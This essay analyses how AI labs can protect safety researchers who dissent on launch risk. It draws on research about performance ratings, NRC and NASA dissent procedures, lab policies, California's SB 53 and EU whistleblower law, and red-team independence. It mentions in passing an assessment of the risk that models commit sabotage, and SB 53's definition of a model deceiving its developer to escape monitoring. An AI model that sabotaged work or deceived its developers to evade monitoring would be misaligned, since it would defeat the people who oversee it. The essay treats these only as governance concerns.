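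Anthropic has also used internal reviewers in this way. When it assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage, its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the conclusions and stated how confident they were in them. Both agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. However, they were reviewing a company report, and nobody's bonus depended directly on their assessments.

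A manager who dislikes a conclusion will probably find more faults in the method. A reviewer can reduce this bias by scoring the method before seeing the final estimate, although the test results will often reveal the estimate. The lab can check for bias by giving two groups of reviewers the same write-up with different results, alarming for one group and reassuring for the other. If the alarming version gets lower scores for method, the conclusion is affecting how reviewers score the method.

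A stronger objection is that grading researchers on their method favours tidy work. Someone who notices a danger that nobody had thought to test for may have only three odd transcripts and an argument. The reviewer should judge such a warning by whether it justified further tests, without expecting a finished study.

Checking also takes time, though AI may make it faster. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by its own model, Claude, which had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude can't lose a promotion over what it reports, but Anthropic trained it, so it may have some of the same blind spots as the staff whose work it checks.

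### Who should write the rating

The manager who signed the risk report has a stake in whether the researcher was right. Her rating would be more trustworthy if someone outside the launch decision wrote it or at least checked it. (Changing whom her whole team reports to is a separate and larger reform.)

*Agency in Hierarchies* (Castro-Pires, 2023) models a manager who benefits from a team's output but doesn't pay its wages. The manager has private information about how hard an employee worked and uses ratings to get as much effort as possible, whatever that costs the firm. In this model, the manager gives only the highest and lowest ratings and applies an easier standard when output is high. If a lab counts launches as output, the same quality of safety work could earn a worse rating in a year when the launch was late. The model also implies that the rater's pay mustn't depend on the rating,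 or the rater would choose whichever rating paid best. An outside rater with a bonus tied to the release date would therefore be no improvement.

Castro-Pires finds that forced rankings beat individual ratings when the manager's information is poor, as it often is in safety work. But the model leaves out that researchers may need to confirm each other's warnings. A forced ranking gives them a reason not to, because a colleague's success could push them down the list.

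**Several raters.** *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2024) tested whether more raters help. Workers in a laboratory counted sevens in blocks of digits, and supervisors used signals that contained random errors to estimate how many blocks each worker had got right. In the second half of the experiment, when ratings determined the workers' pay, single supervisors with one signal were wrong by 2.37 blocks on average. Groups of three, in which each supervisor had their own signal, were wrong by 1.75. The benefit came from the extra information rather than the discussion, since single supervisors who saw three signals were wrong by 1.52 blocks, which was not significantly different from the groups.

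Three raters who have all read the same manager's summary are therefore little better than one. In the experiment, each signal had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 blocks, so averaging three independent signals reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7. If the raters share three quarters of the variance in their errors, averaging reduces it only to 2.7. A lab might notice the problem if the raters' comments all use the manager's phrases, or if the raters agree with each other much more than with a reviewer from another department.

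Colleagues may also trade favourable ratings. *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You* (Artz, Deller and Leonelli, 2025) studied an online retailer where employees nominated their own raters and supervisors could veto them. When two employees rated each other, they gave ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than when only one rated the other. The difference was larger when both had strong incentives to cooperate, which suggests that some of it was strategic. Supervisors were also less likely to veto these pairs, perhaps because they expected people who worked closely together to know each other's work best. In a safety team, two alarmists could protect each other with mutual ratings, and so could two people who want the launch to go ahead. At least one rater should be someone whom the researcher isn't rating and whom neither she nor her manager chose.

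**Calibration meetings** are supposed to correct differences in how managers rate people, which can be large. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2020) found that supervisors at a Scandinavian company gave employees of similar quality very different ratings. The teams of generous raters also did better on objective measures, so a high rating isn't necessarily lenient.

Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, studied a multinational whose committees changed about a quarter of ratings. The changes made ratings more consistent and less lenient, but also pushed them closer together. About 80% of the changes were downward, according to Strategic Finance's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process*, so the committees raised only about one rating in 20. At the retailer that Artz and colleagues studied, committees raised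 one in 50. Perhaps few of the original ratings were unfairly low, but a researcher whose manager resents her warning shouldn't count on a calibration meeting to correct a low rating. The multinational's committees were also less likely to change ratings for people further below them in the hierarchy, so a junior researcher depends even more on her manager.

Managers also don't share everything they know in these meetings. Bol, Braga De Aguiar and Lill, in *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, used data on 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company and found evidence that supervisors shared information strategically. Supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny and defend their ratings had fewer of those ratings changed, and their employees ended up with higher ratings even after controlling for performance. A manager who is tired of a researcher's objections may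 not bother to defend her. Expecting a committee review can also distort the original ratings. *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, a university thesis, reports an online experiment in which supervisors may have rated more leniently because they knew their peers would review the ratings.

An outsider who writes the whole rating may know too little about the researcher's work. It probably works better if the manager rates most of the job and an outsider rates the risk assessments, using the original estimates and test logs. If the outsider never opens the logs and never disagrees with the manager, the lab hasn't gained an independent review.

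### Credit for alarms that prove false

Suppose a missed danger would hurt a lab 20 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and a delay would prevent that harm. The lab should then want a warning whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If researchers warn when the chance is just over 5%, about 19 of every 20 warnings will be false alarms. A manager who treats those false alarms as mistakes is punishing researchers for giving warnings the lab should want.

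The reviewer should ask whether a competent colleague, with the evidence available at the time, would have thought the warning worth raising. Someone should write down the answer before the outcome is known, because a danger that never appeared is easy to dismiss in hindsight.

However, a lab that gives credit for every warning will get too many. Credit should depend on the quality of the evidence, and a researcher who investigates a frightening claim and shows that it is wrong should earn just as much. One sign that a lab is rewarding alarmism is that the number of warnings rises while the share that pass the method check falls. Another is that the people who give the warnings also overestimate risks that can be checked against outcomes. If events that a researcher puts at 30% happen only 5% of the time, leaders have a reason to discount her other estimates too.

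A manager may also avoid the argument by giving everyone a middling rating. Andrews (2015) describes a model by Iván Marinovic of Stanford in which a firm's value is highest when its staff consider their feedback worthless, because honest feedback makes some employees relax and others give up. That may suit a firm that only wants steady effort, but a safety team needs to know whose judgment to trust. If marks for method vary widely but final ratings hardly vary, managers are probably softening the ratings. The lab should also look at promotions, since a manager can rate every objector "Performing" and never nominate any of them.

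### Protecting pay for a fixed term

A lab could promise a researcher that, for two years, it won't fire her or reduce her bonus for disagreeing about risk. It could also let her shares keep vesting during that time if it dismisses her for anything except proven misconduct.

The researcher with $3 million in unvested shares faced an expected loss of $240,000 from pressing an objection, plus $50,000 from a possible lower rating. If half her shares vest within the protected period, these promises would reduce her total expected loss from $290,000 to $120,000. They would cost the lab little if it never intended to punish her.

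Protection against dismissal can reduce effort, though. Ichino and Riphahn (2005) followed 858 new employees at an Italian bank who gained this protection after twelve weeks. Absences then rose significantly, especially among men. Safety researchers may care more about their work than bank clerks do, but a lab would still have to keep some poor performers until their terms ended. It could limit this problem by protecting only people who sign or contribute to risk reports, and by continuing to rate their methods.

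The exception for misconduct could defeat the purpose of a protected term. OpenAI said that it dismissed the three safety staff in October 2026 for breaking information rules, so a protected term would have helped them only if someone independent had decided whether they broke the rules. Renewal could also weaken the protection, because a researcher may become cautious in the months before her manager decides whether to renew her term. If researchers raise fewer objections near the end of their terms, someone other than their manager should decide on renewal, or the terms should be longer and not renewable.

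No frontier lab appears to have published a scheme like this. Like a strong job market, it would protect a researcher's income but not her influence.

### The researcher's file in January

Eleven days before the release, the researcher in the industrial control systems case got late results that convinced her the "low" rating was wrong. Under an ordinary review process, her manager might tell the calibration meeting that she has strong technical skills, that she delivered her section late, and that she should think more about how her conclusions affect other teams. All three points could be true, and nobody at the meeting would learn that she had objected to the report.

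Under the new design, the lab defines "low" as less than a 2% chance that the model helps a novice disrupt an industrial control system within a year. Her file would contain these entries:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 24 September | Her estimate before the manager drafts the report: 1.5% |
| 3 October | Her revised estimate of 6%, with the new test results attached |
| 5 October | The manager's reply: still 1.5%, because the tests left out a safeguard that the released model will have |
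| 8 October | A check by a researcher from outside the launch: 3 of 12 repeated runs got a novice past the point in the report, and the method is sound, but someone should test the safeguard |
| 10 October | The leaders' decision to release on the 14th, with both estimates and their reasons |
| January | Her scores on 40 forecasts that someone could check, compared with colleagues' scores on the same questions |

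In the draft review, the manager still says that she raised her concerns late. The outside checker sees that the last runs finished on 2 October and that she reported them the next day, and asks the manager to correct the sentence. By January, nobody has used the model to attack a power station, but three months without an attack is very weak evidence about whether the chance of one is 1.5% or 6% a year, so the reviewer doesn't count it against her. The manager may have been right about the safeguard and should get credit for giving a specific reason that others could test.

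She may still get an average rating because of her other work. Her manager could also leave her off the next important evaluation, and that decision wouldn't appear in this file. To catch it, the lab would have to compare the assignments that objectors and their colleagues receive over the following year.

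## Internal dissent channels and legal protection

A researcher who objects to a launch may be months away from her next performance review. Even if that review is fair, she needs somewhere to raise her objection while it can still change the launch, and some protection if her manager resents it.

An ordinary misconduct hotline is unsuitable for disagreements about risk because it exists for reports that someone has broken a rule. A researcher who puts a risk at 6% when her manager puts it at 1.5% wants somebody competent to examine her evidence and respond to it before the release, and she isn't accusing anyone of misconduct.

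### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's channel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has run a channel like this since 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. Its Differing Professional Opinion programme lets staff formally dispute a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has adopted. The steps below come from the directive that the NRC approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023).

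Nearly all employees, including managers, may use the agency's dissent channel. Contractors may use it too, but they can't appeal. Employees should normally try an informal conversation first. They then write down the position they dispute, their own view, what could happen if the agency keeps its position, and how urgent the matter is. They can do this during working hours.

An employee's objection goes to a programme manager in the Office of Enforcement, not to her supervisor. If she wants to hide her identity, another manager can file it for her and relay messages, but the programme doesn't accept fully anonymous objections.

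A panel, normally of three people, then examines the objection. One member should come from a list suggested by the employee who raised it. The chair can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss, and the panel should if possible exclude anyone who helped write the disputed position. The panel first agrees with her on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one she asked. It should not consider her possible motives.

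The panel that examines the objection is independent, but its report isn't binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, who has a stake in the original position, normally makes the decision and must give written reasons. The Department of Energy's process is stricter. An official there needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison of federal dissent channels by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. A lab could similarly require a board member to read the panel's report before the lab's leaders can overrule the panel.

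Requiring replies to give reasons matters as much as setting a deadline for them. State Department staff who use the Dissent Channel usually get a reply within 60 days, but POGO found that the replies often don't address the merits of the dissent. Some only restate existing policy.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee who disagrees with the decision on her objection has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top career official, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. The ruling on the appeal is final. The agency keeps the file for 30 years, and she can ask the agency to publish it with or without her name. Managers must make sure the objection doesn't count against her in her appraisal.

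Under the NRC's 2023 directive, the target was 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. Including the time allowed for filing the appeal, the total is 227 business days, or more than ten months. That is too slow for a researcher whose lab is releasing a model in eleven days. Even the NRC's faster "non-concurrence" process for disputing drafts has historically taken 59 business days.

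In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times to 11–21 business days for differing opinions and 11–15 for non-concurrences, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks each objection by safety significance, checks whether it has dealt with the issue before, and has the assigned reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. A lab could easily free up its reviewers in the same way. Ranking is riskier, because someone has to judge how much an objection matters before anyone has examined it properly. Two trial reviews averaged 7.5 days, but both were of non-concurrences, and they can't show whether quick reviews are as thorough as slow ones. The changes were also part of a wider push to license reactors faster.

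### What happened to the people who used it

The NRC makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, and its staff formally dispute very few of them. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions in about ten years. Later figures come from the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018):

| Year | Differing opinions | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
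| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |

The jump in 2017 isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, concluded that such counts don't measure whether the programme works.

Some objections do lead to changes. In 2019 an employee's dissent about reactor fuel led the agency to clarify its policies, but only after he appealed an initial rejection. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes another case, in which staff disputed permission for the Palo Verde plant to keep a reactor running for weeks with one of its two emergency generators out of action. The panel found flaws in the approval.

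People who had filed differing opinions also spoke fairly well of the process. The NRC surveyed the 12 who still worked there, and nine answered. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they were treated fairly, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. The survey didn't include former employees, so it would have missed anyone who left because they were unhappy with the process.

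The figures on retaliation are much worse, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. In a 2013 survey of people who had used the non-concurrence process, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed a promotion, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The agency's inspector general had earlier confirmed that several people's ratings fell right after they objected, but he couldn't establish that the objections were the cause, according to an internal study of reprisals that the agency released in another *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

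POGO also reports that 100% of respondents to a 2016 survey said filing a differing opinion had hurt them. The NRC had blacked out the detailed results, but *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published a leaked copy. Every answer in it was 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, says more than one person told him they had reported negative consequences. That gives the finding some support, but the 100% figure is not reliable enough to quote.

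Very few people complain formally. The NRC study found about five reports of reprisal in three years, but could not report their outcomes because nobody collected that information centrally. The study suggests that people may stay quiet because the agency could refer their complaint back to the managers they are complaining about.

The views of staff in general are probably the best guide to whether the programme encourages dissent. In 2015 about a third of NRC employees thought using either process harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. About 62% would have been willing to use one. Of the 15% who wouldn't, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. But 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45% in 1998.

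The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for dissent, a written ban on retaliation and awards for dissenters, but many of its staff still expect dissent to have negative consequences for them. An AI lab that copied the procedure should expect its staff to have similar doubts. It could address some of these doubts by having one person outside the management chain record every complaint of reprisal, and by publishing what happened to objectors' performance ratings and promotions.

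### NASA's procedure after Columbia

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the damage. NASA later created a dissent procedure that staff can use before a decision is final, which makes it better suited to a launch decision than the NRC's main programme.

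NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines "Formal Dissent", the agency's term since 2020, as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges "not in the best interests of NASA" and important enough for higher management to review promptly. Under the earlier version, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter had to specifically ask the agency to record and resolve the disagreement. An explicit request distinguishes a formal objection from a remark in a meeting, which a manager may sincerely not remember as an objection.

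The two sides then write a single document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. If there's no time, they can argue the case aloud. A dissenter who loses can appeal up to the head of NASA, and at least two appeals had gone that far by 2020.

NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold until the dispute is resolved. A manager can still go ahead, but has to acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. A lab needs a similar rule, because otherwise a single employee could block every launch or leaders could defeat every objection by waiting.

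The joint document would have been useful in the industrial control systems case. The researcher and her manager could have agreed that the model got novices past the stated point in a fifth of the runs, and that those runs left out a safeguard. They disagreed about how much the safeguard would help. Leaders would have seen from the document that a few days of testing the safeguard might settle most of the dispute, which they couldn't tell from "6%" and "1.5%" alone.

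NASA's procedure has weaknesses too. The agency keeps no central record of dissents, so nobody can easily tell how often people use the procedure or how they fare. Two cases that one NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months. The policy bans retaliation but doesn't specify a penalty.

The procedure also works badly for general protests. FLYING reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees addressed a formal dissent to NASA's interim head about "rapid and wasteful changes" across the agency. That dispute was too broad to resolve with a joint page of agreed facts.

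NASA has a separate safety reporting system for people who don't want to be identified. They mail their concern to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing it on. Staff had used it at least 808 times in 33 years, but non-critical cases usually took 9 to 18 months.

### What the labs have promised

The labs' published commitments mostly cover breaches of their own safety frameworks, which describe how the labs will test models and when they will add safeguards. The commitments contain much less about honest disagreement.

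| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | Raising Concerns Policy (October 2024) and Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Google's Code of Conduct |
| Who receives a report of a breach | The Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if staff prefer | The contacts in the Raising Concerns Policy | Google's general reporting channels |
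| Route to the board | The officer reports substantial breaches, and complaints about the officer can go to directors | A board committee oversees safety decisions, and the board can reverse them | None specific to the framework |
| Deadline for answering a disputed risk rating | None | None | None |

Anthropic promised in 2024 that non-disparagement clauses in its contracts wouldn't stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Google tells employees in its code of conduct to "speak up" if they see something they think isn't right, and bans retaliation against people who report possible violations.

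None of these documents appears to guarantee that a minority view on a risk rating will reach the board. OpenAI's board can overturn a launch decision, but directors who receive only the majority's conclusion have little reason to. A lab could fix this with one sentence: "Any contributor to a risk report may attach a dissent of up to two pages, which goes to the board unedited before the launch decision."

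The companies wrote these commitments themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its scaling policy in 2026. A researcher should read the current version of a commitment before relying on it.

An appeal also has to fit the launch schedule. In the case, the leaders decided on 10 October to release on the 14th, which left four days for an appeal. The board would have to name in advance a director who could answer an appeal within two days. The release would stay on hold until the director answered, unless the chief executive accepted the risk in writing.

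### California's SB 53

The main US law on this subject is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The researcher in the case clearly works on such risks. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned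 from Anthropic in September, might not qualify, and a communications officer who notices a misleading public statement probably wouldn't. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises these limits and warns that they could discourage employees with reasonable concerns.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry but not contractors, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The law protects only reports of legal violations, so it does not protect an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

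The law protects a disclosure if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, according to the text at FindLaw. Those rules penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework, so breaking a commitment in that framework can be a breach that staff may lawfully report.

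A covered employee can make the disclosure to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer can't prevent the disclosure by contract or retaliate against her for making it.

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation, and share summaries of disclosures and responses with officers and directors every quarter. The company must also remind staff of their rights each year.

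SB 53 guarantees that some concerns reach the board, which the companies' own policies mostly don't. But a concern raised just after one quarterly summary could wait three months for the next, and the law doesn't require anyone to answer it on its merits or delay a release.

The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* sets a lower standard for using the anonymous channel than for protection from retaliation. An employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone whose belief is sincere but unreasonable could therefore use the channel properly and still lack protection if the company identified her.

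An employee who sues must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment, though it doesn't have to be the only or main reason. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. A court can also block the punishment while the case continues, and can make the developer pay her legal fees if she wins.

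This protection helps most when a lab dismisses an employee both for breaking a rule and for objecting, because the lab has to produce strong evidence that it would have dismissed them for breaking the rule even if they had never objected.

### Federal and European law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI even if no law had been broken. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

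Existing federal law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, and Google's staff already had it because Google's parent company is public. The law might cover a researcher who believed the company had published a risk report to mislead investors, but not one who simply disagreed with a rating.

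The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It works through each member country's own laws, and it is broader than SB 53 in several ways:

- It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees, whatever their role.
- Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months.
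- A worker can go straight to the authorities without telling the company first. The European Commission's AI Office has run its own reporting tool since November 2025.
- Once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered some harm, the employer has to prove that it had a good reason for what it did.

To be protected, the worker still has to report a breach of the law. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so skipping a promised test might count as a breach. A rating of 1.5% that should have been 6% might not, if the company reached it honestly. It's unclear how far a researcher in San Francisco could rely on these EU rules. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where Britain's own whistleblower law applies instead of SB 53 or the directive.

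Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including that staff can openly challenge decisions about systemic risk and that people who assess risk have enough independence and suitable incentives. This is closer to protecting ordinary dissent than anything in SB 53, though the code's terms are very general.

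### One estimate sent to five people

Suppose the researcher works in California and wants to send someone her 6% estimate with the test results attached. She first has to check whether SB 53 covers the danger. An incident counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also happen in one of a few listed ways. A cyberattack, for example, counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

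If the novice in her tests directs each step of the break-in, a court might decide that it isn't the kind of cyberattack the law describes, even if it could black out a city. She would have a stronger claim if the model did most of the work alone, or if the lab had ignored its own framework when it rated the danger low.

The table assumes that she clears this hurdle.

| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect her? | What could still go wrong |
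|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | The manager signed the report and may not pass her estimate on |
| The board | Probably, because directors have authority over the company's staff | A quarterly summary may arrive after the release |
| California's Attorney General or a federal agency | Yes | The agency may do nothing before the release |
| An outside assessor | No | The lab may treat the message as a leak |
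| A journalist | No | The lab may dismiss her and sue her for revealing secrets |

SB 53 doesn't protect an employee for talking to an outside assessor, even though the assessor may understand the evidence better than anyone else she could tell. If her job includes working with assessors, she depends on the lab's own rules about what she may share. OpenAI and the three safety staff it dismissed in October 2026 disagreed about such rules. A lab that wants assessors to hear doubts should tell staff in writing that they may send assessors dissenting estimates.

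Federal trade secret law gives her some extra protection if she confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law, but not if she tells a journalist. Under the EU directive, a worker can be protected when going public if the company and the authorities have failed to act, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A release in eleven days might meet the imminent danger test, but relying on that without legal advice would be a serious risk.

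An employee should normally raise a concern with her manager first and keep a dated copy of what she sends, if the lab's rules allow it. The exchange affects whether she has reasonable cause for her belief. If the manager replies that the tests left out a safeguard and she goes to the Attorney General without addressing that point, her belief will look less reasonable than if she had explained why the safeguard wouldn't help.

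### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Legal rights have often done little to prevent retaliation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

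The 82% figure comes from cases in which employees accused their companies of serious wrongdoing and the cases became public. It leaves out cases in which a manager quietly listened to an employee and fixed the problem. It is therefore a better guide to what happens when an internal channel has failed and the employee goes outside than to a safety researcher's chance of losing her position after objecting to a launch.

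Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% where no such reward was available. SB 53 offers no reward. A researcher who wins her case may recover her losses and her lawyers' fees, but she has to be willing to lose her income first. However, rewards could encourage people to exaggerate.

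### What the law can't reach

A dismissal has a date, a decision-maker and usually a stated reason. A promotion that doesn't happen may have none of these.

Suppose 30% of researchers at a certain level get promoted each year, and a manager's resentment lowers one researcher's chance to 20%. Her average wait for a promotion rises from about three years and four months to five years. But out of 100 researchers in her position, 80 would miss promotion in the first year, and 70 of those would have missed it anyway. So if she isn't promoted that year, there's only a one in eight chance that the resentment was the reason.

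Under SB 53, an employee who is passed over for promotion has to show only that her disclosure contributed to the decision, which is easier than proving that it changed the result. She still needs some evidence, and employers often say that other candidates were stronger, both when it is true and when it is an excuse. The EU directive explicitly treats a withheld promotion or a negative performance assessment as possible retaliation and requires the employer to justify it. That helps, but an employer can nearly always find a respectable reason for preferring someone else.

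Other penalties are even harder to challenge in court. If a manager leaves a dissenting employee out of meetings or important evaluations, she may never find out. Even if she does, a judge can't order people to ask for her opinion or take it seriously.

A lab can detect patterns across many promotion decisions that no individual employee could prove. In 160 decisions about people who had objected to a launch, it would expect 48 promotions at a usual rate of 30%. If the real rate for this group had fallen to 20%, it would see about 32, and the gap would be nearly three times the standard deviation expected from chance. The lab would need to compare the objectors with colleagues of similar rank and performance, and to be careful about using ratings to measure performance, because resentment may have lowered the objectors' ratings too. SB 53 doesn't require labs to make this comparison.

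## How to make an internal red team independent

A lab can employ a red team whose job is to find faults and raise objections. But the leaders who want to launch a model usually choose the team's head, set its budget and decide who reads its findings, so the team can have the same reasons to keep quiet as everyone else at the lab.

### What to check

A lab can call a red team independent when the team is independent in only one respect, such as sitting in a different department. Asking who holds specific powers over the team is more useful than asking whether it is independent.

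Who has the power to remove a red team's head is an especially good indication of how independent the team is. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to a different role in research. Mądry had set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that he had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the move, but there is no public sign that anyone outside its management had to approve it.

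Companies have already dealt with the problem of independence for their internal auditors, the employees who check accounts and controls. The profession's standards call for the board to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the head of internal audit, as well as the audit plan and budget. A lab could adopt the same rule for its red team.

A lab can also weaken a red team without acting against its leader, by refusing the team staff or computing power. And if the head of research approves the red team's performance ratings, its members have the usual incentive to agree with the head of research.

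Who reads a report first also matters. OpenAI originally planned for its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that reviews risk reports, to send every report to the company's leaders and board at the same time, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group sends its recommendations to the leaders, and a board committee can require reports from those leaders. Directors who have to ask for a report need to suspect a problem before they ask.

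A red team that can publish its findings inside the company is harder to ignore, because colleagues who have seen something similar can add to those findings. The team may never learn of these colleagues if it only reports upwards.

It isn't obvious that a red team should be able to veto a launch. People will blame its head for a disaster she allowed but rarely for a benefit she delayed, so she has a reason to be too cautious. One compromise is to let the team's objection delay a launch for a fixed period, say five working days, while the leaders answer it in writing.

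The audit below applies these questions to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as the 2025 framework describes it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still refers readers to the same rules for launch decisions.

| Question | Records to ask for | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The approvals for the last appointment and removal | The chief executive or a delegate appoints the chair and members. Members serve one-year terms |
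| Who sets the budget and members' pay? | The last budget request, the sum granted, and who signed the ratings | Leadership provides the resources. OpenAI hasn't published who rates the members |
| Who receives its findings? | The dates on which each person got the last three reports | Leadership. The board committee can require reports |
| What may it see? | Requests for access that someone refused or delayed | Relevant reports and other material on each covered launch |
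| Can colleagues read its findings? | The internal page and its access list | Staff can request a summary, with limits for sensitive information |
| Can it delay a launch? | Each time it advised against one, and what happened next | No. Leadership can decide without it, but the board can reverse the decision |

The auditor should rely more on records of what happened than on the rules, because a red team may have the right to see everything and still wait three weeks for a password.

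The board committee has more power than the advisory group. In September 2024 it gained the authority to delay launches, and Sam Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). But OpenAI said at the time that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, so the committee may learn about a launch's risks from leaders who want the launch to go ahead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A director who knows the subject can ask better questions, but still needs a way to hear from the staff who ran the tests.

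### Inside research or on a separate line

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

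A good argument supports Chen's position. A safety researcher who helps plan a training run can suggest leaving out dangerous data or adding a way to monitor the model. Someone who first sees the finished model eleven days before release can do little except ask for a delay. Changes are usually easier to make early, and colleagues are more likely to listen to someone who has been helping them for months.

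A separate reporting line for safety is meant to help when safety and speed conflict. If the head of safety and the head of research both report to the chief executive, they can ask the chief executive to settle disputes they can't resolve themselves. A manager responsible for both can settle a dispute privately, without anyone higher up learning of it, and even an excellent manager would have to decide which of their own two goals to sacrifice.

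OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times:

| Date | Change | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved the Superalignment team after both its leaders left | It was integrating the work more deeply across research |
| October 2024 | Closed the AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left | It supported Brundage's decision to work elsewhere |
| April 2025 (reported) | Spread Preparedness work across several teams | It had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group |
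| February 2026 | Closed the Mission Alignment team after 16 months | This was a routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | Put safety teams under a head of research and safety | Safety would shape decisions earlier |
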